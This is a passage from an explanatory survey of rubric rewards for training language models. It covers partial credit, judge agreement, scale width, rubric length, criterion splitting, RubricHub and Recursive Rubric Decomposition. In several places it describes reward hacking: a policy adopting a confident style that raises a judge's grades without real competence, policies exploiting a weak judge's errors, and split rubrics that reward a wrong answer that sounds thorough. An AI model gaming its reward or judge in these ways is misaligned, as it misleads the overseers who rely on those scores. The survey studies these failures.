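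The strict mapping probably also offsets some of the leniency of rubric judges. But it removes the reward for partly meeting a criterion, which matters most on criteria that the policy rarely meets in full. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers fully meet a criterion, 40% partly meet it and 50% don't meet it at all. With the strict mapping, all eight answers in a group get the same verdict on this criterion 43% of the time. With three grades, this happens less than 1% of the time. In many of the tied groups, some answers partly meet the criterion and others don't meet it at all, but they all get the same reward for it.

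Ties do less harm in StepFun's system than they would under GRPO. The team used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average, so a group of equal rewards can still change the policy. Each criterion was also one of many, so a tie on one need not make the total rewards equal. The finished agent scored 61.4% on *ResearchRubrics* under three-grade scoring, between Perplexity's agent and OpenAI's. This score is weak evidence of whether the mapping helped, because it also reflects two earlier stages of training.

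The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* claims that the mapping makes the agent approach expert-like behaviour faster, and cites the lower agreement on partial verdicts as the reason. Lower agreement is a good reason to distrust a middle grade, but it does not show that a reward of 0 is more accurate than 0.5. The mapping removes only the disagreements between "partially" and "not", and it increases those between "fully" and "partially" from half a point to a whole point. In the invented table above, the average difference between the judge and the annotators rises from 0.245 to 0.27 after the mapping, because the judge confuses "partial" with "satisfied" more often than with "not satisfied".

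### What a single cutoff hides

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues for keeping the middle grade. He assumes that the judge forms an underlying score for each answer and compares it with a cutoff. A pass-or-fail verdict shows which side of the cutoff the score is on, but not how far from it.

In the warfarin example, suppose a reply passes the criterion about bleeding if its underlying score is above 0.7. Four replies have scores of 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, so two pass and two fail. If we multiply each score's distance from 0.7 by 1.5, the scores become 1.0, 0.775, 0.55 and 0.325. The two weaker replies are now worse, but the verdicts are the same. With a second cutoff at 0.4, between "partial" and "not met", the change shows up because the last reply drops from partial to not met.

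The theorem extends this from individual answers to everything the verdicts can show about a policy. It assumes that the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a cutoff t, the share of answers that pass is

pass rate = Φ((μ − t) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Only the ratio (μ − t)/σ affects the pass rate. If the mean's distance from the cutoff and the standard deviation both double, the pass rate stays the same. The table compares two policies related in this way.

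| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fully met (above 0.7) | 31% | 31% |
| Partly met (0.4 to 0.7) | 53% | 29% |
| Not met (below 0.4) | 16% | 40% |

A pass-or-fail judge reports 31% for both policies, although policy B misses the criterion completely more than twice as often. A second cutoff gives two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation, so the grades determine both.

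Adding other criteria doesn't solve the problem. Cole proves that each pass-or-fail criterion can be stretched by its own factor without changing even the combinations of verdicts across the rubric. If every criterion has at least three grades and the cutoffs stay fixed, all these factors must equal 1. A fourth or fifth grade doesn't restrict the factors any further, and each adds another cutoff that has to stay fixed.

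Cole tested this with answers to mathematics problems from MATH and university science problems from SciBench. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded each answer on seven criteria. He fitted his model to 8,192 early answers from each set and then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, making 14 artificial changes across the two sets.

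None of the changes affected the pass-or-fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees, but all of them were visible with three grades. The total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, ranged from 0.023 to 0.115. A statistical test on 1,024 answers would detect each change at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. However, this test requires the exact distributions. A team monitoring a real training run would have to estimate them, and would therefore detect changes less often.

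These tests confirm that a third grade can reveal such a stretch, but they don't show that training tends to produce one. Cole searched the policy's answers and found no natural change that was both harmful and completely invisible to the judge. The assumption of fixed cutoffs is also doubtful, because on both sets of problems the estimated cutoffs moved during training by much more than sampling error would explain. Moving cutoffs are also one possible reason for the low agreement StepFun found on partial verdicts.

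Cole's model also treats ordinary improvement as a change in one general factor that affects all the criteria together. On MATH and SciBench, this predicted changes in the grades much better than assuming no change, but on HealthBench it did worse. He suggests that medical tasks vary so much that a policy can improve on one criterion without improving on the others. This failure does not refute the theorem about stretching, which does not need the general factor, but it does make the method harder to use for telling improvement from reward hacking in medicine, where developers often have to rely on rubrics.

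Even on MATH, some changes cannot be detected with any number of grades. If a policy learns a confident style that raises the judge's score on every criterion in the same proportions as real competence would, the judge gives it the same grades as a better policy. Cole constructed two such cases with identical grades, although the predicted accuracy of the answers differed by 18 points. He does not claim that three grades detect all reward hacking, or that he has a working detector. He recommends keeping at least three grades and checking gains against outside evidence, such as correct answers withheld from training.

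Cole did not compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three. But if the cutoffs between grades are stable, we can use his assumption that underlying scores follow a bell curve to estimate when partial credit should help. If 55% of answers fully meet a criterion, 15% partly meet it and 30% don't meet it, the correlation between the reward and the underlying score is 0.80 with two grades and 0.84 with three. If only 10% fully meet the criterion and 40% partly meet it, the correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.87. So partial credit should be most useful while a policy rarely meets the whole criterion, and should lose much of its value once most answers do.

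### Where judges disagree about the middle grade

The instability of the middle grade also depends on the kind of disagreement it causes. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used six judge models to grade plans made up of several tool calls, such as two calculations on a bank transaction followed by a combined risk score. The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the structure of the inputs, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A program scored the same plans against a correct sequence of calls.

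When judges could see the correct sequence, two judges gave the same grade 79.1% of the time on average. Between 94% and 97% of the disagreements involved the middle grade, so only about 1% of all pairs of verdicts paired a 0 with a 1. This supports StepFun's observation that judges disagree mainly about partial credit, and it means that most disagreements are only half a point apart. If a team removed the middle grade, some of these disagreements would vanish and others would become full-point disagreements, depending on whether the judge who gave the middle grade chose 0 or 1 instead.

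The same experiment shows that judges can agree more without being more reliable. Their agreement rose to 92.6% when they did not see the correct sequence, which Verma and colleagues attribute to a prompt that told judges to give full marks by default. On the hardest requests, the judges' grades were further from the program's scores than on easier ones, and all six judges did about equally badly.

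Changing the default to 0.5 brought the grades closer to the program's scores by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models that wrote plans, and by at most 1 point for the other three. A default of full marks therefore hid many mistakes by weak models. In training, it would also give GRPO few differences between grades to learn from. However, Verma and colleagues did not train a policy with these grades, and tool calls have a more definite structure than most answers that need a rubric.

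### Wider scales

If a third grade between pass and fail adds useful information, a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 might add more. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three scales with 12 graduate students and six language models. Both groups scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on every scale. The study measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores match. An ordinary correlation can reach 1 even if one group always scores higher.

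| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic statements (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

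Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore varied the range of numbers, not how finely raters could divide quality, and its result is not evidence that six grades are better than eleven. If finer scales were harder to use, agreement should also have been lowest on the scale from 0 to 100, but it was lowest from 0 to 10. The results for each benchmark are also uncertain because they rest on only 25 items.

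The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral, the smallest judge, to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Changing the scale altered any one judge's agreement by at most 0.072. A team with a weak judge would therefore probably gain more by replacing it than by changing its scale.

The study still gives a reason for caution about wide ratings of open-ended answers. On MT-Bench, the same judge's scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of only 0.74 after rescaling, and for Mistral it was 0.48. People scoring summaries from 0 to 5 agreed closely with each other, but the models agreed much less. The inconsistency across scales matters for Likert rewards, such as the overall ratings from 1 to 10 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because changing the scale in the prompt could change which answers the policy learns from. A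 designer can also get finer scores from a judge with few grades by using the probabilities it assigns to each grade.

### Graded preferences from human raters

The theoretical case for finer grades is clearer for human raters. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu et al., 2024) makes this case for raters who compare two answers to train a reward model. Usually, a rater can only say which answer is better. With ordinal feedback, the rater can also call one answer slightly better or declare a tie.

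Suppose answer A should win with probability 0.7. Pass-or-fail labels are 1 when a rater chooses A and 0 otherwise, so their average is 0.7 and their variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Now suppose raters can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, and that 40% choose A and 60% declare a tie. The average is still 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, but the variance falls to 0.06. The usual training loss is linear in the label, so both sets of labels give the reward model the same target on average, but the labels with ties are less noisy.

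The argument holds only if the graded labels are correct on average. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd, the idea that individual raters' errors should balance out. Under this assumption, they prove that finer feedback reduces a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise, and in their experiments it also produced better reward models. If raters declare ties to save effort, the average moves toward 0.5 and the reward model learns preferences that are too weak.

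The same condition tests a judge's middle grade better than macro F1 does. A reward of 0.5 is right on average if the answers the judge calls partial are worth about half credit on average, even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In the invented table for 100 criteria, the judge gave 16 partial verdicts, and the annotators agreed with only three of them. They called eight of the others satisfied and five not satisfied, so the 16 were worth an average of 0.59. A reward of 0.5 is close to that, while StepFun's mapping would give them all 0.

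## Experiments that varied the number of criteria

Adding criteria can make a reward finer even if each criterion is still judged pass or fail. A team has to train the same policy several times with rubrics of different lengths to find out how many criteria are worth having.

### Four to twelve criteria per picture

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of criteria used to train models that generate images from text prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini writes a rubric for each prompt by proposing criteria in several rounds and then selecting the most important ones. For a prompt that asks for a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater, the criteria include that there is exactly one white cat, that the sweater has navy and white stripes, and that the dog is kicking or dribbling a ball. The same model then checks each image against one criterion at a time,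 and the reward is the share of criteria the image meets.

One experiment varied the number of criteria for a policy with 3.8 billion parameters and tested it on GenEval, which checks whether pictures show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The overall score averages six categories, three of which appear here.

| Criteria per prompt | Overall | Counting | Position | Colours of two objects |
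|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 45.6% | 72.0% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 46.3% | 75.8% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 61.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| 12 | 84.3% | 61.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% |

Going from four criteria to ten raised the overall score by 6 points, and going to twelve lowered it by 0.4. A lower score for position more than accounts for the drop. Feng and colleagues suggest that the extra criteria were redundant or barely relevant and added noise. They may be right, but with GenEval's 553 prompts and four pictures for each, the difference between two overall scores has a standard error of about one point, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The experiment therefore shows that the gains level off, but not that twelve criteria are worse than ten.

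It is also unclear why more criteria helped. A short rubric gives coarser scores and also leaves out some of what the prompt asked for. With four criteria, training hardly improved counting, perhaps because many of the rubrics had no criterion about numbers. With ten, the policy may have improved because the reward covered counting, not because it divided quality more finely. Comparing ten different criteria with ten that only reword the original four could separate the two effects.

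The finer scores probably helped too. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 pictures, and the algorithm trains on four of them, including some of the highest scorers. Suppose that a picture meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others. With four criteria, 41% of pictures get full marks, so on average six or seven of the 16 tie for first. With ten criteria, only 11% get full marks, so the algorithm can usually rank the best pictures.

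Ten criteria may also suit GenEval in particular, because o4-mini's instructions for selecting criteria prioritize what GenEval measures and reserve six or seven of the ten places for it.

Feng and colleagues also trained a policy on continuous scores for each criterion instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. It scored 81.7% overall, compared with 84.7% for the policy trained on pass-or-fail verdicts. Few studies compare grading scales by the policies they produce, and in this one the coarser scale did better, at least for requirements that a picture either meets or doesn't. Feng and colleagues think finer scores can still help with gradual qualities such as colour.

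### More criteria behind a single choice

More criteria can also help a judge without making the reward finer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that a judge comparing two pictures more often chose the one people preferred when its rubric had more dimensions. The experiment tested only the judge and did not train policies on rubrics of different sizes.

The method starts from pairs of pictures that people have already ranked. A model that can read images writes several rubrics, five by default, explaining why people preferred one picture of each pair. The method then tests whether each rubric yields the same preference, and revises or discards those that fail. Another model merges the remaining rubrics into one structured rubric, which the judge reads before it compares new pictures.

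The judge makes only one choice per pair, however long this rubric is. In training, the winning picture gets a fixed positive reward and the losing picture gets a fixed negative one, so extra criteria can improve the policy only by making that choice more accurate. The method doesn't allow ties, so there are none for extra criteria to break, and two equally good pictures still get opposite rewards.

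This result seems to conflict with Liao and colleagues' finding that judges become more lenient when they read a long list of rules. But a judge that is equally lenient toward both pictures can still choose the better one, so long rubrics may harm comparisons less than they harm separate scores.

The effect of the whole rubric gives some idea of how much its length could matter. On four sets of human preferences, adding the rubric raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small judge, by 3.0 to 6.3 points and the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.7 to 3.8 points. The standard deviations over three evaluation runs were 0.1 to 0.4 points, so these gains are probably not random variation in judging. Those deviations don't measure how much accuracy would vary if the method wrote the rubric again from other examples. A more accurate reward also doesn't always train a better policy, as Razin and colleagues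 showed.

### Rubric size in search and reasoning tasks

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a much wider range of rubric sizes on text. Their method searches for the facts that a good answer to a question should contain and turns them into criteria. In this experiment, the model being trained, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, generated the rubrics. A judge marked each criterion pass or fail, and all criteria had equal weight. The team trained four policies with GRPO on 1,000 prompts and changed only the requested rubric size.

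| Criteria requested | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 80.8 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 54.0 | 73.3 | 79.8 |

The first three benchmarks require the model to search for information, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest rubrics gave the best results on ResearchQA and LocalSearchBench, while the smallest rubrics did best on all three multiple-choice tests.

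Results on the search tasks do not improve steadily with rubric size in Mei and colleagues' table, although the paper says they do. With 15 to 25 criteria, the ResearchQA score fell to 62.2, well below the score before training and about 8 points below the scores for both the next smaller and the next larger rubrics. There is no obvious reason why about 20 criteria would damage a policy when both 7 and 28 improve it slightly. A bad training run or a poor set of rubrics seems a more likely cause. If one run can go wrong by 8 points, the largest rubrics' 1.7-point lead over the smallest is weak evidence that more criteria help.

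They report no repeated training runs or significance tests for this comparison, but other results in the paper give some idea of the noise. One fixed model scored 80.0 on MMLU with 100 test questions and 85.0 with 400. Two policies trained on the same rubrics from different starting points differed by 3.0 points on GPQA and 2.5 on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA gap between the smallest and largest rubrics is also 3.0 points.

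The advantage of short rubrics on the multiple-choice tests is more convincing. Averaged over the three tests, the policy trained on the shortest rubrics scored 3.8 points higher than the one trained on the longest. With 400 questions per test, this is about twice the standard error that comes from the choice of questions, so the policy trained on short rubrics is probably better at these tests. It is unknown whether new training runs would give the same result.

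The difference between tasks may come from how they are scored. ResearchQA scores answers against a list of criteria, so a policy that has learned to cover many points should do well on it. A multiple-choice question requires one correct conclusion. If one criterion checks that conclusion, it makes up about 17% of the reward in a rubric of six criteria but only about 2% in a rubric of 45.

The ranges in the table are also not exact counts. The scores for 5 to 8 criteria are identical to those of the first self-written version in the main experiments, whose rubrics averaged about ten criteria, so the model may have written more criteria than requested.

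The content of a rubric's criteria can matter as much as their number. Rubrics written by GPT-5 and Gemini averaged nearly the same number of criteria, 11.4 and 10.8. (Another count in the paper gives 24 for GPT-5, perhaps because it includes the descriptions of grades within a criterion.) GPT-5's rubrics produced the higher score on ResearchQA, 73.7 against 71.7, while Gemini's produced the higher score on LocalSearchBench, 40.0 against 37.1. These differences are as large as most differences between small and large rubrics.

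Longer rubrics are also more likely to contain a false criterion. One self-written rubric about preventing strokes rewarded answers for recommending that patients take warfarin together with a newer anticoagulant for a time, which conflicts with standard practice. If 2% of criteria were false, the chance of at least one false criterion would be 11% in a rubric of six and 60% in a rubric of 45, though each false criterion would count for less in the longer rubric.

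### Maximum viable atomicity

Designers can lengthen a rubric by adding new requirements or by splitting existing ones. Splitting is riskier. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, by a team at the data-labeling company Surge AI, advises testing the smallest meaningful unit, a principle it calls "maximum viable atomicity." Units smaller than that can reward answers that are confidently wrong.

Suppose a user asks what it will cost to feed 40 guests at £18 each with a 10% discount. The correct total is £648. A designer could grade the response on one criterion or split that criterion into five. The table compares a correct answer that gives only the total with a wrong answer that sounds thorough.

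| Criterion | "It will cost £648." | "40 guests at £18 each, less your 10% discount, comes to £702." |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit: the total is £648 | 1 | 0 |
| Split: mentions 40 guests | 0 | 1 |
| Split: mentions £18 each | 0 | 1 |
| Split: mentions the discount | 0 | 1 |
| Split: gives a total in pounds | 1 | 1 |
| Split: the total is £648 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward from the five split criteria | 0.4 | 0.8 |

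With the split rubric, GRPO would favour the wrong answer over the correct one. Every verdict in the table is accurate, so a better judge would not help. The designer could make the correct answer rank first by giving the item for the correct total more than three times the weight of each of the other four, but those four verdicts would still add little of value.

Merging too many criteria causes a different problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often mark a compound requirement as met when the answer satisfies only part of it. The Surge AI team gives no precise rule for how large a criterion should be. A designer could ask whether meeting a criterion would make the answer better for the user even if nothing else improved. Getting the total right would, but mentioning 40 guests would not.

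The team also tests every criterion against a judge before using it. The criterion's writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the writer revises any ambiguous wording. For example, one criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart", so the writer defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. The writer then edits the sample answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

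The second step matters because a judge that passes everything would agree with the author about any good answer. But two answers are a small test, since a judge that errs at random 10% of the time would still get both right 81% of the time. The procedure is better at finding badly worded criteria than at measuring how often the judge errs. It also can't cover every answer that the policy will learn to write.

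The Surge AI team then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 prompts. Each prompt had 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, and the reward was the share of those criteria that the response met.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on new prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF (following instructions) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

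The gains are large for so few prompts, and the last two tests come from other teams. An all-or-nothing reward would have given this small model very little to learn from, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro meets every criterion on only 40.4% of the prompts in the team's public benchmark. A much larger model, GLM 4.6, also improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on simulated office tasks after training on expert rubrics.

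These experiments do not isolate the effect of granularity, because they varied neither the number of criteria nor how finely the criteria were split. The result for the small model also comes from a single training run. The gains may come as much from carefully chosen prompts and tested wording as from the size of the criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* leaves separating these influences to future work.

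### Whether the best number depends on the judge

A weak judge might need a shorter rubric because it makes more mistakes, or a longer one so that more of its mistakes cancel. The reliability formula implies that a longer rubric makes the score more reliable only if the judge's errors are less correlated with one another than the true verdicts are.

Feng and colleagues compared four graders in their picture experiment, using their standard rubrics of ten criteria.

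| Grader | Overall | Counting | Colours of single objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.2% | 45.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 79.1% | 45.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 79.6% | 50.3% | 94.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 81.2% | 56.9% | 91.5% |
| o4-mini | 84.7% | 61.3% | 94.2% |

Better graders produced better policies, but the policy trained with the smallest grader and ten criteria scored about the same (79.1%) as the one trained with o4-mini and four criteria (78.7%). Over these ranges, the number of criteria mattered about as much as the choice of grader. No experiment varied both together, so the results can't show whether a small grader would do better with fewer than ten criteria.

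The results by category suggest that the kind of criterion may matter more than the number. With the smallest grader, training improved colours as much as with o4-mini but did not improve counting. A team with a small grader could keep the colour criteria and count objects with a program, instead of shortening the whole rubric.

A poor training result can also make a judge look worse than it is. When Feng and colleagues trained a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters, its counting score fell from 25.0% to 24.7%. They attributed o4-mini's grading mistakes to the poor quality of the pictures. But when o4-mini chose the best four of eight pictures from the untrained model, the counting score rose to 37.5%. Its verdicts therefore contained useful information about counting, and something else must have contributed to the failure in training.

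*Auto-Rubric as Reward* found a similar pattern with stronger judges. The image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 on GenEval before training. Training raised the score to 0.74 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, 0.78 with GPT-5 and 0.80 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the rubrics seem to have changed along with the judge, so better criteria may explain part of the difference. These scores are not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues, who rewrote the test prompts and measured 0.81 for the same generator before training.

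More precise wording may help a small judge more than a change in the number of criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model to widen the gap between a judge's scores for better and worse answers. During training, the average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters, while the number of criteria stayed at three or four. In some subjects, the model first split requirements into many small items and later merged them into fewer, more detailed ones. This is consistent with maximum viable atomicity, though the excessive splitting was a temporary stage of training and not a separate experiment.

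The longer criteria specify exactly what the judge should look for. In mathematics, one criterion containing the expected answer, such as a maximum area of 144 for a shape with a perimeter of 48, came to carry 80% of the rubric's weight. A small judge can check for that number even if it can't solve the problem. This fits Shan and Shao's account of the system, in which the model had to write more precise criteria because the judges were small.

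Such a rubric depends heavily on one verdict. If the other 20% of the weight is split equally between two criteria, the effective number of criteria is only about 1.5, so the judge's errors hardly average out. If the expected answer is wrong, most of the reward is wrong too. A policy could also learn to state the right number without sound reasoning.

More specific criteria don't always produce a better policy. The self-written rubrics of Mei and colleagues became more specific over successive rounds of training. Between the first and second rounds, the average criterion grew from 15 to 24 words, and the share of rubrics with numerical thresholds rose from 4% to 42%, while the number of criteria stayed at about ten. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 77.5 to 74.3, which they attribute to overly specific thresholds. A fresh copy of the starting model trained on the second round's rubrics scored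 76.8, so some of the fall may have been noise or an effect of the earlier training. Still, a criterion that a judge can easily verify can be too narrow to improve the policy much.

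## RubricHub and Recursive Rubric Decomposition: making coarse criteria finer

A rubric that separates a policy's answers early in training may stop separating them as the policy improves. If each answer has a 70% chance of meeting a criterion, all the answers in a group of eight meet it in about 6% of groups. That share rises to 43% if each answer's chance is 90%, and to 78% if it is 97%. A criterion that every sampled answer meets is saturated. It adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out of the advantages whatever its weight. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, a saturated criterion also weakens the others, because its weight stays in the denominator of the reward and shrinks the remaining differences.

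In *RuACT* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei counted how often this happens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using groups of eight answers. Across 122,768 checks of a criterion against a whole group, the criterion was saturated in 35.7% and unreachable, meaning no answer met it, in another 25.2%. In about 61% of the checks, therefore, the criterion gave GRPO no difference between answers to learn from.

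That share barely changed during training, so this set of rubrics did not become much less informative overall. Other rubrics lose their signal quickly, as the fixed rubric did in DRACO's experiments.

*Chasing the Tail*, an ICLR 2026 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, argues that the differences among good answers matter most. A policy trained for long enough writes mostly good answers, but it can still hack a reward that doesn't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. The method compares pairs of strong answers and repeatedly refines the rubric to separate them.

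### RubricHub's three stages

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to build a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Medicine and science each make up 27% of the questions, and the rest cover instruction following, writing and general chat.

The team produced each rubric in three stages. First, a language model wrote criteria after reading the question, a sample answer and a list of principles, such as testing one thing per criterion and relying on observable evidence. The sample answer was meant to keep the criteria from being generic. Second, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote their own versions, and a model merged them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.

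In the third stage, a model read two of the highest-scoring answers and added harder criteria for qualities in them that the merged rubric did not yet reward. For a programming question, the merged rubric might reward correct code, and a harder criterion might require the code to handle an edge case without becoming slow. The easier criteria stay in the rubric, so a weak policy can still receive some reward.

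The finished rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria, although the principles recommend between 3 and 25. The rubrics are hard to saturate. Even a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters earned only about 60% of the available points.

To test each stage, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on its medical rubrics, then evaluated the resulting policies on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

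| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, no extra steps | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and sample answers | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage improved both scores. On HealthBench, the principles and sample answers account for more than half of the total gain, and the harder criteria for less than a quarter. On LLMEval-Med, the harder criteria account for half, but that result is less certain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, what appears to be the same set-up scores 75.3 instead of 79.5, and this 4.2-point difference is larger than the gain from the harder criteria.

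*RubricHub* also rewrote the rubrics for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained the model on both versions. The new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The questions were the same, but the old rubrics came from older models. GPT-5.1 alone reached 60.9 on *RubricHub*'s own questions, so much of the improvement may come from a better rubric writer rather than from the three stages.

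The best version of the 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. Before reinforcement learning, the team had fine-tuned this version on 30,000 GPT-5.1 answers, each the best of six for its prompt. Reinforcement learning without that step gave 66.2, so the rubric rewards were enough to come close to GPT-5 on this test. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the best version scored 58.5, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5. The smaller model had become very good at covering the criteria in medical rubrics, but it had not caught up with GPT-5 in general.

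### RubricHub's judges

Li and colleagues measured how well judges of different sizes agreed with people on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also trained policies with different judges.

| Judge | Agreement with people | HealthBench after training | LLMEval-Med after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.58 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
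| Qwen, 30 billion | 0.74 | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.74 to 0.80 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | 0.74 to 0.80 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The team concluded that judges' agreement with people hardly improves above 30 billion parameters. But the policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge scored about 4 points lower on HealthBench than policies trained with larger ones. Perhaps the smaller judge's remaining mistakes were easier for a policy to exploit, which a test on fixed answers wouldn't reveal.

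The team used gpt-oss as the judge in its main experiments because the largest Qwen judge was several times slower. OpenAI made gpt-oss, HealthBench and the model that grades HealthBench answers, so the training judge and the test grader might share preferences. This probably didn't inflate the HealthBench score much, since training with the largest Qwen judge led to an almost identical score.

Adding negative criteria, which describe mistakes, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on these criteria and left them out of the training reward. A more detailed rubric can therefore produce a worse policy if the judge applies the added criteria inaccurately.

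### How Recursive Rubric Decomposition splits a criterion

*RubricHub* adds harder criteria once, at the end. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method from Meta that keeps splitting criteria until it finds no more useful ones.

The method starts with eight sample answers to a prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reads them and writes an initial rubric. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. Each proposal then has to pass two filters:

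- The first removes a criterion if it favours the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, over those of GPT-4o.
- The second removes a criterion if it contradicts an existing one or if an existing one already covers about 70% of its meaning.

The process stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, a test of judges, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The table works through this for the criterion about bleeding in the warfarin example, with invented verdicts.

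| Criterion | Sample answers that meet it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 8 | Split into the next two |
| Names a warning sign of bleeding, such as black stools | 5 | Passes the filters, then split into the last two |
| Gives the warning in a single sentence | 2 | Removed, because the weak model's answers meet it more often |
| Tells her to get urgent help if she notices a warning sign | 2 | Kept |
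| Says that black stools can be a sign of bleeding | 5 | Removed as a repeat |

The original criterion gave all eight answers the same credit. The new criteria reward answers that would help the patient by telling her what to look for and what to do about it.

The first filter could also have been wrong to remove the criterion for a short warning. It did so only because a weaker model happened to write shorter answers, and the patient might well prefer brevity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity, caution or a refusal, and recommend switching it off for such tasks.

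The threshold of two in eight is also demanding, because it selects for criteria that most answers from strong models fail. A small policy may almost never meet them, so the method could turn saturated criteria into unreachable ones, which also give GRPO no signal.

### What the splits produce

Shen and colleagues' published examples show both the benefits and the risks of splitting criteria. For a legal question about malicious prosecution, a criterion in the initial rubric is whether the answer considers the elements of the offence. The final rubric lists all four elements, so a judge can check the answer much more easily.

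In another example, a user asks for an email, "as short as possible", that sells website optimization to shop owners. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical details. The final rubric has 30 criteria. It still rewards concise language, but it also rewards case studies, a metaphor, statistics, an explanation of the process and details of technologies such as caching. No short email could meet most of these criteria, so a policy trained on this rubric would probably learn to write long emails.

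The filters also missed some problems. Two of the 30 criteria reward the same point about search rankings. For a question about Greek influence on science, the initial rubric penalizes answers that attribute modern ideas such as peer review to the Greeks, but the final rubric rewards answers that link Greek debate to peer review.

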